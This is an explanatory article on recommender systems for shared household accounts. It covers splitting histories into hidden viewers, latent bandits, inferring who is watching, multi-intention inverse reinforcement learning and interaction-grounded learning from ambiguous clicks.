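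The method did much better on 300 accounts that the researchers made by pairing Netflix users at random, where 88% passed the equivalent test. When the task was to detect whether an account was shared at all, the probability that the method scored a shared account above a single-user one was 0.98 for the Netflix pairs and 0.77 for the real households. The real households are the better guide to shared televisions because the Netflix test was easier. The Netflix pairs were strangers, while people who live together may have similar tastes, and the researchers had drawn the pairs from accounts that their own method already classed as having one user.

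Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to about 54,000 Netflix accounts with at least 500 ratings each. They classified about 17,600 as shared using a standard criterion that penalises extra viewers, and 4,072 using a stricter one. The true number is unknown. In one of these accounts, half of the eight films most clearly tied to one hypothetical viewer were children's and family films, and half of the other viewer's were dramas. This suggests a child and an adult, but one adult who watches different films in different moods could produce the same ratings.

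A service can use such a split without knowing who is watching, by giving each imaginary viewer an equal share of the recommendations. In the real households, lists built this way contained 14% more of the members' favourite films than lists from a single profile. But the separate profiles predicted individual ratings about 14% worse. Blending them with the single profile gave better results than the single profile alone in both respects. A parent and child watching together may still find nothing suitable in a list of thrillers and cartoons, because it leaves out the documentary that both would accept but neither would choose first.

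Viewing logs have no star ratings, so other methods rely on timing. *User identification within a shared account* assumes that members of a household differ in both taste and viewing time. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) explains that the method divides the day into periods, treats each period as a separate imaginary viewer, and merges those whose viewing is similar. The method's developers reported recommendations three to eight times better than a standard method's. The approach suits a child who watches every Saturday morning, but not one who happens to watch at nine one evening.

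Verstrepen and Goethals (2015) proposed a method that needs neither ratings nor times. It scores a title by its similarity to part of the account's history instead of all of it, so a new cartoon can score well because of a few earlier cartoons, even if the account has played fifty thrillers. In *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*, Jing, Lian and Wang (2025) created their test accounts by merging the histories of two randomly chosen users, so their tests also separate strangers, not relatives.

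*Time Interval-enhanced Graph Neural Network for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) is one of the later neural methods that assume a fixed number of hidden users. It tunes that number for each application, since nothing in the data identifies the members of an account such as a family's television account. *Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) also assumes that one person mainly uses the account at a time, and estimates who that is from the latest item, so it does not account for a parent and child watching together. *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour* (2025) fits mixture models to television viewing and is more flexible, because a profile can represent one person or several. A parent and child who watch together could in principle have their own profile.

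Mixed histories can also worsen recommendations for people who don't share an account. If many accounts contain both a father's science fiction and a son's cartoons, a recommender learns that the two go together and offers cartoons to a science fiction fan who lives alone. Jing and colleagues simulated this on two shopping datasets and one of short videos. They trained the same model once on single-user accounts and once after mixing the histories of half the accounts, then tested both versions on the same users, whose histories were left unmixed. The share of relevant items in the top ten recommendations fell by 38% for clothing, 20% for beauty products and 14% for videos. They had deliberately strengthened the false links between 50 pairs of items, so the size of the drop is specific to their simulation. Adding information from the items' images and text reversed most of the drop, and in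 some cases raised performance above its original level.

### Inferring who is watching during a session

A split viewing history describes the possible viewers, but a recommender must also identify which of them is watching tonight. The latent bandit of Hong and colleagues tries to do this, starting each session with reward models the platform has already learned.

Hong and colleagues built an optimistic version as well as the one that draws a state at random from the posterior. The optimistic version recommends the title with the highest predicted reward under any state not yet ruled out. It rules out a state once the observed rewards fall further below that state's predictions than chance would explain.

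An optimistic algorithm risks showing a thriller while a child is watching. For the viewer who is sometimes with a child, the thriller can earn 1.0 in one state and the cartoon can earn 1.0 in the other, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer the cartoon. If it starts with the thriller while the child is there, it learns of its mistake from the bad response. With the noise level in Hong and colleagues' simulations and a planned run of 500 recommendations, it would still treat "viewer alone" as a possible state about half the time after one thriller, and would need to show a second to be nearly certain of ruling that state out.

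The first experiments used synthetic data with ten actions and five states. When the reward models were nearly right, the latent bandits learned much faster than ordinary bandits that started from scratch. When the reward models had larger errors, the simpler latent bandits did worse than the ordinary ones in the worst tenth of runs. A version that also sampled the reward model from a distribution representing its uncertainty still did better than the ordinary bandits in those runs.

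The second test used MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings. Hong and colleagues kept 1,353 users and 1,124 films. They used half of the ratings to group the users into five clusters and the other half to simulate the responses of 100 users. At each step, the algorithm chose among 20 films from different genres. The version that allowed for uncertain reward models again achieved the highest ratings, and its advantage over the simpler version was largest for the worst-served tenth of users.

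In this test, each latent state was a type of person, and each simulated user's type stayed fixed throughout. The results support using the method to identify a new customer's type quickly. They are weaker evidence that it can identify which member of a known household is watching, and the test didn't cover viewers changing partway through the evening.

Gopalan, Maillard and Zaki (2016), in *Low-rank Bandits with Latent Mixtures*, study a problem closer to the household case, and give a shared smart television as an example. All accounts share a few taste profiles, and each account has its own mixture of them. At the start of a short session, one profile is drawn at random from the account's mixture and stays fixed for at least three recommendations. The algorithm is not given the profiles or the mixtures.

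The method learns the profiles by multiplying together the rewards of two, and then three, recommendations from the same session and averaging the products over many sessions. Titles that do well together suggest a shared profile. Pairs alone generally leave several sets of profiles that fit equally well. Triples identify the right set under certain conditions, so a session needs three steps. One condition is that every account has some chance of drawing each profile. A separate bandit for each account then learns how that account mixes the profiles.

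This method's regret grows with the number of profiles times the square root of the number of accounts and interactions, up to logarithmic factors. Treating each account separately would replace the number of profiles with the square root of the number of titles, which is worse when the catalogue is large and the profiles are few. But learning the profiles may require an enormous number of sessions, because the guarantee contains a term that grows with the ninth power of the number of titles, which is a billion for ten titles. Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be large and say it's unclear whether their approach allows much improvement.

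Their regret also uses a lower standard than Hong and colleagues' does. It compares the algorithm with the best single title for the account's whole mixture, rather than the best title for whoever is watching. For the viewer with the child, that single title is the documentary. An algorithm that showed it every night would have zero regret, but it would still fall 0.40 per session short of one that knew who was watching.

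### When the child leaves the room

Hong and colleagues leave changing states to future work, but a short calculation shows why they matter. Suppose the screen offers the viewer one cartoon trailer after another, and the child is there for the first three. The viewer plays all three, which raises the probability that the child is present from 30% to 99.5%. Then the child goes to bed, and the viewer ignores every later trailer.

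An algorithm that treats the state as fixed gives the old evidence full weight. After one ignored trailer, it still estimates a 98% chance that the child is present, and after three, a 71% chance, so it continues to favour cartoons. It switches to the documentary after the fourth and to the thriller after the fifth. If the trailers come between full-length programmes, the evening is over by then.

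The usual remedy is to let the state change between observations. Suppose the algorithm gives a child who is present a 14% chance of leaving before the next trailer, and an absent child a 6% chance of arriving. These rates keep the long-run chance that a child is present at 30%. With the same responses, the algorithm now chooses the documentary after two ignored trailers and the thriller after three.

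The faster algorithm is also easier to mislead. If a lone viewer ignores three trailers and then plays one out of curiosity, this algorithm raises the probability that a child is present to about 40% and switches from the thriller to the documentary. The fixed-state algorithm would put the probability at only 4% and stay with the thriller. Designers therefore have to choose how quickly the system discounts older evidence. The right rate depends on how often people come and go, which the account doesn't record either.

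If the people watching change with nearly every recommendation, adjusting how quickly the system forgets past responses doesn't help much, because each response comes from an audience that has already left. The system then does best to rely on evidence from the present moment or to choose something acceptable to everyone in the household.

### Profiles, prompts and age estimates

A service could avoid much of this inference by observing who is watching or by asking. Jing and colleagues mention device identifiers, phone sensors and face verification, but note that on a smart television these may not work or people may not accept them. People in the same room share the television remote, so its use doesn't identify one person the way a phone's use usually does.

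Services that ask who is watching usually do so through profiles. Netflix, for example, shows a "Who's watching?" screen, and a parent can set up a children's profile with a restricted catalogue. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2012 that people find log-in screens a nuisance, especially on devices without a keyboard, and that some may share an account partly to avoid revealing who lives in the household. In a survey for *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), about 95% of participants who used streaming services with several profiles still shared their account, but this figure doesn't measure how often people choose the right profile.

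Viewers choose a profile to indicate who is watching, but most profiles represent one person. When a parent and child watch together, the parent can open the adult profile, where the recommendations don't account for the child, or the children's profile, which may hide a documentary they would both enjoy. Either way, the service adds what they watch to one person's history, which affects what that person sees when alone.

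A system can still learn from the choice of profile if it allows for mistakes. Suppose the parent always uses the adult profile when alone, but also leaves it open in half of the sessions with the child. An open adult profile then lowers the probability that the child is there from 30% to about 18%. This is still too high to recommend a thriller, because a thriller does so much harm if the child is watching. The parent would have to switch profiles in nearly two-thirds of the sessions with the child before an open adult profile justified recommending a thriller. An open children's profile, however, would be strong evidence that the child is there.

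A prompt that accepts more than one name would directly record who is watching together. Four people can form 15 audiences, too many for most households to supply data on each. But most group viewing happens in pairs, so a service would need to learn only a few audiences well. It could fill the gaps with a rule for combining individual tastes, as Chaney and colleagues did. The prompt must also be worth the interruption. In the viewer's case, a correct answer adds 0.40 per session if the system has no other signal, but only 0.24 if it already has the signal from the trailer. It therefore makes sense to ask only when the evidence is unclear and a mistake would have serious consequences.

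In August 2025, YouTube began using software in the United States to estimate whether account holders are under 18, whatever birth date they gave. The software uses signals such as their searches, the categories of video they watch and the age of the account. If it estimates that someone is under 18, YouTube turns off personalised advertising and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of video. Adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the error with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie. Critics objected to people having to hand over such data because of a software mistake.

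The software estimates the account holder's age, which may not help when a household shares a television. It may correctly estimate that a parent's account belongs to an adult while a six-year-old is watching. If children use the account heavily, the software could also underestimate the parent's age, and the parent would then face the restrictions late at night, when the children are asleep.

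## Two kinds of viewer in one feed

An age estimate describes the viewer, but a recommender needs to know what the viewer wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from the viewer's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, and the system searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

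The approach suits a feed because each choice affects later ones. A viewer who skips a comedy after watching three in a row may love comedy and simply want a change. To allow for this, the model describes the viewer's situation at each moment as a state, such as how much comedy they have just watched, and specifies how each action changes that state. The reward for action *a* in state *s* is a weighted sum of features, such as enjoyment and time spent, and the weights are the unknowns. For any set of weights, the method works out *Q(s, a)*, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. It then assumes that people choose by the rule

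P(*a* in state *s*) = e^*βQ(s, a)* / (sum of e^*βQ(s, a′)* over all available actions *a′*),

where *β* sets how consistently they pick the best action. This is the exponential choice rule from the viewer's example, extended to include the future. The method adjusts the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* that infinitely many reward functions make any given behaviour optimal. In their example, somebody crosses a grid by a short route that avoids some puddles. The walker may dislike puddles, or may have picked one of many equally short routes by chance. Their method infers a dislike of puddles because that makes the observed route more probable. This is a reasonable guess, but a single walk is weak evidence for it.

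### A simulated feed

econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a simulation in which two kinds of viewer share a feed. In each period, a viewer watches something from category A, B or C, or leaves for good. Watching a category makes the viewer more tired of it, while their appetite for the others recovers. The same four features determine everyone's reward, but the two types weight them differently.

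| Feature of the reward | Weight for binge viewers | Weight for samplers |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the category (gain) | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Being tired of the category (cost) | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Spending time (cost) | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Keeping other categories fresh (gain) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Binge viewers therefore keep watching one category, while samplers switch often and leave sooner. The simulation drew 250 viewers, each equally likely to be either type. For 40 periods, each viewer followed the optimal policy for their type, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The estimators received the viewers' choices but not their types.

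The main method, AIRL-Het, fits one reward per type of viewer. It trains each reward against a classifier that learns to distinguish real choices from simulated ones. The comparison methods, AIRL and MCE-IRL, fit a single reward to all viewers. AIRL is the basic version of AIRL-Het, and MCE-IRL is a standard alternative. The scores below measure the distance between the recovered policy and each type's true policy, from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no actions in common.

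| Method | Rewards fitted | Distance from binge policy | Distance from sampler policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-Het | 2 | 0.331 | 0.640 |
| AIRL | 1 | 0.364 | 0.960 |
| MCE-IRL | 1 | 0.094 | 0.892 |

AIRL-Het put 249 of 250 viewers (99.6%) in the right group, but its policy for samplers was far from the true one. Sorting only requires a viewer's choices to fit one reward better than the other, and even a rough description of each type may be enough for that.

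The single rewards favored one type of viewer rather than compromising between the two. MCE-IRL came close to the binge policy and almost completely missed the sampler policy. According to econirl, a single reward fits whichever type is easier to fit. Samplers also leave sooner, so the data include fewer of their viewing choices, which probably adds to the imbalance.

According to the documentation, a single averaged reward matches no real viewer, but MCE-IRL described binge viewers much better than AIRL-Het did. Averaged over the two types, both methods were about 0.49 from the truth, though AIRL-Het described the worse-off type better. AIRL-Het also beat AIRL on both types, so its weaker result for binge viewers may come from the training method rather than from fitting two rewards.

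econirl's *AIRL-Het* reports a second simulation, in which people following a serial can read on, wait or quit. Here the method put only 89.5% of them in the right group, but its policies were within 0.06 of the true ones. A service therefore can't judge how well it has recovered people's goals from how well it has sorted them.

Both simulations rely on two anchors, credited in econirl to a 2026 working paper by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. Without them, a developer could add a bonus for entering a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it without changing anyone's best choice. The anchors prevent this by setting the reward for leaving the feed to zero for every type in every state, and the value of the state that follows to zero. In a household, leaving the feed may be worth more at a child's bedtime than when the viewer is bored. The method would then wrongly attribute that difference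 to the programmes.

### Fitting the goals and sorting the sessions

If a service knew which goal produced each session, it could fit each reward separately. If it knew the rewards, it could work out which goal best explained each session. Expectation-maximisation, a general method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977, alternates between these two tasks. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied it to inverse reinforcement learning with *K* goals and *N* sessions:

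1. Choose *K*. Give each goal *j* random reward weights *θⱼ* and a random share *ρⱼ* of the sessions, with the shares adding up to one.
2. For each session *i* and goal *j*, calculate *Lᵢⱼ*, the probability of the session's choices under that goal. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The probability that session *i* came from goal *j* is then *zᵢⱼ* = *ρⱼLᵢⱼ* / (sum of *ρₖLᵢₖ* over all goals *k*).
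3. Set each share *ρⱼ* to the average of *zᵢⱼ* over all sessions. Refit each reward, counting session *i* with weight *zᵢⱼ*, so that *θⱼ* maximises the sum of *zᵢⱼ* log *Lᵢⱼ*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose there are two goals with equal shares, and a session has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second. The probability that it came from the first goal is

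(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.010 / 0.0125 = 0.8.

The session then counts as 0.8 of a session when the method refits the first reward, and as 0.2 when it refits the second. If the only other session has a 0.1 probability of coming from the first goal, that goal's new share is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. Even if the refitted rewards left the likelihoods unchanged, the first session's probability of coming from the first goal would fall to about 0.77 in the next round.

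Zhang and colleagues' method for splitting household ratings is similar, but it assigns each rating entirely to one imaginary viewer, whereas expectation-maximisation can divide an ambiguous session between goals. Long sessions are usually less ambiguous because each choice multiplies the odds. If each choice is 1.5 times as probable under one goal as under the other, ten such choices raise the probability of the first goal from 50% to 98%.

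Once a system has the rewards, it can apply the same calculation to a new session. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then average the reward functions, weighted by the probability of each goal, and choose the best policy for that average. This expected-value rule selects the documentary when the system can't tell whether the child is there. The rule assumes that the recovered rewards share a scale, but differences in how consistently people choose can distort that scale.

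One test of the method used 12 paths across a grid, five by a walker who avoided puddles and seven by one who ignored them. The method grouped the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between groups. In another test, a person drove in a simulator in four styles, including one that avoided collisions but allowed going off the road. Given a new drive in that style, the method made much better use of the data than fitting one reward to all the drives or learning from the new drive alone.

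### Where the search starts

Expectation-maximisation can stop at a local optimum, where no small adjustment improves the fit but a very different set of rewards would fit better. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) reduces this risk with a warm start. It summarises each session by its feature totals, such as the distance driven on each type of road, then groups similar sessions with an ordinary clustering algorithm and fits one reward to each group. Expectation-maximisation then starts from these rewards.

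The comparison of starting points used 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each with three goals and 100 recorded paths. The reward error below measures how much value a system would lose by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Starting point | Rounds needed | Misfit to new paths | Sorting error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
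| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The random start fitted new paths only 2% worse than the warm start, but its average reward error was about 80% higher. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts behaviour could easily miss this error. The warm start did about as well as a method that had the true labels. But the goals in this test were easy to tell apart, because each walker preferred a different kind of ground. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the warm start is close to a stable solution when the groups are well separated, but a parent and child who like many of the same programmes would not meet this condition.

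Their second test used taxi journeys recorded in Porto in 2013 and 2014, on a map with almost 300,000 road segments. The warm start in the table cut the average training time from about 198 minutes to 68, with a similar fit. A simpler version, which used each group's average features as its initial reward weights, did not save time. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to poorly separated groups. Nobody knew the drivers' true goals, so the test couldn't measure the reward error.

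### When the goal changes during a session

The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assumes that each session has one goal. Suppose a parent watches cartoons with a child for the first half of the evening and thrillers alone for the second. The early choices are 16 times as probable under the goal for watching together, and the later ones are 16 times as probable under the goal for watching alone. If the goals have equal shares, each half taken separately would give its own goal a probability of 94%. Over the whole session, the evidence cancels out and each goal gets 50%. The next refit therefore counts the cartoons, at half weight, as evidence of what the parent likes alone, and the thrillers, also at half weight, as evidence of what suits the child.

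AIRL-Het does not solve this because it treats a type as a lasting trait of a person or a whole sequence. Other methods let the goal change from one choice to the next. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation (2023)* uses a Markov chain, in which the next goal depends only on the current one. The earlier calculation, which gave the child a 14% chance of leaving before each trailer, follows the same rule. The rule's weakness is that a child who has been up for three hours is no more likely to leave than one who has just sat down.

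*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a model called PRISM, which replaces the fixed share of each goal with one that a recurrent neural network recalculates at every step from the history so far. SWIRL, a 2025 method, also uses history, but by adding past states to the current one. In a maze with 127 positions, remembering two positions requires 127², or 16,129, states. PRISM's network can instead learn from the data how much of the past matters.

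They first tested PRISM on simulated walkers who became more likely to give up on their destination each time they hit a barrier. PRISM recovered both goals more accurately than the Markov chain, with errors of 2.40 for reaching the destination and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12. A single-reward method did better than PRISM on the first goal, with an error of 2.06, but worse on the second, with 6.74. As in the simulated feed, the single reward described one goal well at the expense of the other. These figures come from the paper's table, which contradicts the statement in its text that PRISM had the lowest error on both goals.

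On recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze, PRISM found three patterns that resembled seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, it gave the mouse's actual next move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. Training in this experiment penalised rapid changes of goal, so the clear divisions between goals partly reflect that penalty. PRISM needs complete recordings and a model of how actions change states, so it can't yet track a viewer's goal while they are still watching. In preliminary tests of a version suited to live use, Sheng and colleagues found the rewards harder to interpret.

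Allowing goals to switch also makes the rewards more ambiguous, since the reward could differ at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning (2025)* deals with this by looking for the sequence of rewards with the fewest switches. That assumption suits an evening when the child goes to bed and a parent takes over better than one when the two keep alternating.

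### How many goals

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set *K* to 5 in the puddle test, although there were only two kinds of walker. The algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. The copies were harmless because splitting weight among identical rewards doesn't change the weighted average. However, extra goals don't always become copies.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid fixing the number in advance. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a goal the model has not yet used. A common way to apply it is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant where each new customer joins an occupied table or starts a new one. With *N* sessions in total, the prior probability that a session belongs to an existing goal is

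(number of other sessions with that goal) / (*N* − 1 + *α*),

and the probability that it belongs to a new goal is *α* / (*N* − 1 + *α*). The concentration parameter *α* controls how readily new goals appear. With 100 sessions and *α* = 1, a goal that accounts for 60 of the others has a prior probability of 60%, and a new goal has 1%. The method then multiplies these probabilities by how well each goal explains the session.

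*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) reduced the computation this approach needs. In each round, its algorithm takes one step towards a better reward instead of refitting the reward completely, and resamples the goals to drop unlikely ones. The algorithm is still guaranteed to find only a local optimum.

In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent rewards that depend on combinations of features. All goals share most of the network, and each has a small final part of its own. In grid worlds with between one and six true goals, fixing the number at two or five produced worse policies when that number was wrong. Inferring the number made performance less sensitive to how many goals there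 were. However, the method still requires choosing *α*. In a test with three true goals, values of *α* between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while higher values produced more goals and worse policies.

Predicting new behaviour well doesn't prove that a model has the right number of goals either, and in two of PRISM's tests the final choice depended on human judgement about which patterns made sense. In the mouse data, PRISM's average log-likelihood on held-out sequences rose from −0.65 with three goals to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues describe this as a plateau from four onwards and chose three, partly because the maze had two obvious purposes, water and home. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, the score rose from −1.17 with four goals to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers presented four because the additional goals covered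 brief gripper adjustments that they couldn't interpret as distinct activities.

### When a cluster is not a goal

For the robot arm, the four patterns were approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling. These are useful descriptions of behaviour, but the operator may have had only the goal of moving the object throughout. Viewing sessions can also fall into groups that differ in behaviour but share a goal.

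Suppose a viewer wants the same light entertainment every evening. On the television, the next episode starts automatically, and the viewer lets it run 90% of the time. On a phone with autoplay off, they start the next episode only half the time. A model that does not record the autoplay setting may infer two goals, one to binge and one to sample, although the viewer's tastes are the same on both devices.

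A different menu can have the same effect. Suppose the lone viewer from the earlier example chooses by the exponential rule, with the thriller worth 1.0, the documentary 0.6 and each cartoon 0.2. If the screen shows one of each, the viewer picks the cartoon 21% of the time. If it shows one thriller, one documentary and eight cartoons, the viewer picks a cartoon 68% of the time. A model that records the plays but not the menu could misclassify the second session as viewing with a child. If the recommender then shows more cartoons, the viewer will play more of them, and the classification will look correct.

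People may also pursue the same goal with different amounts of care. A tired viewer makes more random choices, which can look like weaker preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a single true reward and people who fall short of the best behaviour by different amounts. The method requires those amounts as input, but a viewing log doesn't record them. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) combines different rewards with different levels of choice noise in one mixture.

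Rajasekaran and colleagues suggest that separate clusters may instead point to a feature missing from the reward. A viewer who wants to be in bed by eleven may choose films early in the evening and short comedies later. Two rewards could explain the pattern, but so could one reward with a feature for whether the programme ends in time.

The simulated feed can't distinguish these explanations, because it gives everyone the same three categories and its types differ only in their rewards. A service could learn more by changing the menu and checking whether each recovered reward still predicts what people choose. This test is hard to pass even when the groups do correspond to real rewards. In the serial simulation, econirl found a regret of up to 0.015 after the rewards changed and 0.007 after an action was removed, but 0.119 after a change in how actions lead to new states.

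The service could show randomly chosen rows in some sessions so that the menu there didn't depend on the time or device. If the groups disappeared, the menu probably caused them. If they remained, habit could still explain them, so the service would also need to vary defaults such as automatic play.

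## An image feed in which a click means different things

Varying the menu can show whether a group of sessions reflects a goal or only the choices on screen, but not whether two people mean the same thing by the same action. On an image feed, one user may click a picture because they like it, another to look at it closely before hiding it, and a third out of habit. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) try to learn what each user's reactions mean instead of fixing the meaning in advance.

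In a 2018 study, readers of online news clicked on articles that they strongly disliked 15% of the time. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which people disliked half of the items they clicked on. Time spent on a page is not much easier to interpret than a click. A common rule counts a click as meaningful if the reader stays for at least 30 seconds, but a 2014 study found that reading time also depends on the page's topic, length and readability.

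These studies show that a click is a poor measure of satisfaction. Other studies offer weaker evidence that a click means different things from different people. According to Maghakian and colleagues, a 2013 study found that older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and a 2017 study found that men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. The groups may use clicks and dislikes differently, but the recommendations may also have suited one group better.

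### Learning without seeing the reward

The method is a form of interaction-grounded learning. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach for devices such as a prosthetic arm that has to learn its user's signals. As in a contextual bandit, the system receives a context *x* and picks an action *a*. The action earns a reward *r*, but the system observes only some feedback *y*. In an image feed, *x* is the user, *a* is the image, *r* is the user's satisfaction, and *y* is a click, a like or no reaction at all. In the latent bandits of Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the system observes the rewards and has to infer the hidden state that affects them.

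Without further assumptions, no method can solve this problem. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran et al., 2022) points out that the feedback might only repeat which user saw which image, which the system already knows. Even informative feedback has two opposite readings. Suppose one user clicks on the images they like, while another has exactly the opposite tastes and clicks on the images they dislike. Both click on the same images, so the clicks alone can't show which user is enjoying the feed.

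The 2021 method chooses between the two readings by assuming that random actions usually fail. It trains a decoder, which gives each kind of feedback a score between 0 and 1, together with a policy for choosing actions. The aim is for the policy to beat random choice by as much as possible on the decoded score. If feedback depends only on the reward, this lead equals

(policy's true average reward − random choice's true average reward) × (average score when *r* = 1 − average score when *r* = 0).

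The lead is also positive when both factors are negative, as when the worst policy is paired with a reversed decoder. Suppose the task is to name a handwritten digit, where a random guess is right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with the correct decoder has a lead of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with the reversed decoder, has a lead of only (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so training picks the correct pair. With only two possible answers, both pairs would have a lead of 0.5, so the lead would not favor either one.

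Xie and colleagues tested the 2021 method on this task. The system received a picture of a 1 when its guess was right and a picture of a 0 when it was wrong, but it was not told what either picture meant. It named 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a bandit that received the rewards and 90.6% for a classifier trained on the right answers.

A system could also solve this test by sorting the feedback pictures into two clusters, but clustering doesn't work in general. The same paper describes ten tasks. In each task, a different digit signals success, and each failure produces one of the other nine digits at random. When the system guesses at random, it is right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every task. A method therefore can't tell which digit means success from the feedback alone, and must also use the contexts and actions that led to it.

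### Three assumptions about how people react

The versions of interaction-grounded learning differ in what the feedback may depend on besides the reward.

| Version | Assumption | Meaning for an image feed |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | Given *r*, feedback is independent of *x* and *a* | All users react in the same way to all images they like |
| Action-inclusive (2022) | Given *r* and *a*, feedback is independent of *x* | Reactions may vary between images, but not between users |
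| Personalised (2022) | Given *r* and *x*, feedback is independent of *a* | Reactions may vary between users, but each user reacts in the same way to all images they like |

The wrong assumption can make a method much less accurate. Xie and colleagues tested the action-inclusive version on tasks built from 271 classification datasets, with feedback that contained both the system's answer and whether it was right. The original method got 15.7% of answers right, less than the 25.3% from always giving the same answer. The action-inclusive method got 35.7%, and a bandit that saw the rewards got 58.0%. On the 83 largest datasets, the action-inclusive method came closer to the bandit, with 50.1% against 58.4%.

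A second test simulated brain scans of somebody imagining one of three digits. The system displayed a guess, and the next scan mixed the person's perception of that guess with their judgement of whether it was right. The original method did no better than chance. The action-inclusive method got 89.1% right with 1% noise in the feedback, but only 64.3% with 10% noise. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) went back to the original assumption in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* and proposed a way to enforce it during training.

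Neither of the first two assumptions suits a feed whose users have different habits. The personalised version allows for those habits but requires each user to be consistent across content. This assumption fails if a user presses "like" on funny pictures but looks at sad news photographs without reacting, and is glad to have seen both. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on content too. If feedback could depend on the user and the content in any way, the problem would again have no solution.

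### Guessing which image the user saw

The earlier methods learn by comparing feedback from different users, which doesn't work if a click means satisfaction from one user and annoyance from another. The personalised method instead uses who the user is and how they reacted to infer which image they probably saw. This step is called inverse kinematics, after a technique in robotics for working out which movement put a robot in its present position.

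The derivation starts from Bayes' rule:

P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*y* | *a*, *x*) / P(*y* | *x*).

The next step splits P(*y* | *a*, *x*) according to the possible rewards. Under the personalised assumption, the image affects the feedback only through the reward, so P(*y* | *r*, *a*, *x*) simplifies to P(*y* | *r*, *x*). A second use of Bayes' rule then gives

P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = sum over *r* of P(*r* | *x*, *y*) × [P(*r* | *a*, *x*) P(*a* | *x*) / P(*r* | *x*)].

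The first factor is the probability that this user's feedback signals reward *r*. The factor in square brackets is the probability that the user saw image *a*, given that reaction.

This equation doesn't determine the rewards by itself. It still holds if the labels of two rewards are swapped, or if one factor is made larger and the other smaller. The method therefore also assumes that most of every user's reactions are neutral, with *r* = 0, and that, for a given user, each kind of feedback corresponds to exactly one reward.

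If a reaction is neutral, perfect decoding leaves only the *r* = 0 term in the sum. Its denominator, P(*r* = 0 | *x*), is more than one half, and P(*r* = 0 | *a*, *x*) can't exceed 1, so the posterior of the image is less than twice its prior. Whenever the posterior is more than twice the prior, the method infers that the reaction was not neutral.

Suppose a feed chooses among ten images with equal probability, so each has a prior of 0.1. If a user clicks only on the one image they like, a click raises that image's posterior to 1, well above the threshold of 0.2. If they don't click, each of the other nine images has a posterior of about 0.11, and the method treats the reaction as neutral. The posteriors depend on how much a user's clicking varies with the image, not on how often they click. If a user clicks on everything, or clicks at random 30% of the time, a click gives no clue about which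 image they saw, and each posterior stays at 0.1.

Without the majority assumption, the method can swap the meanings of a click and no click. Suppose the user clicks on every image they like. If they like four of the ten images, a click gives each of those four a posterior of 0.25, which is still above the threshold. If they like six, a click gives each only 0.17, so the method treats a click as neutral. The absence of a click then gives each of the other four images 0.25, so the method interprets not clicking as a strong reaction.

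A good recommender mostly shows images people like, which seems to rule the method out. To correct for this, the system gives less weight to images it shows often, so that the data resemble what it would have collected by choosing among the candidates at random. The correction doesn't help if an earlier stage has already narrowed the catalogue to images the user will probably like.

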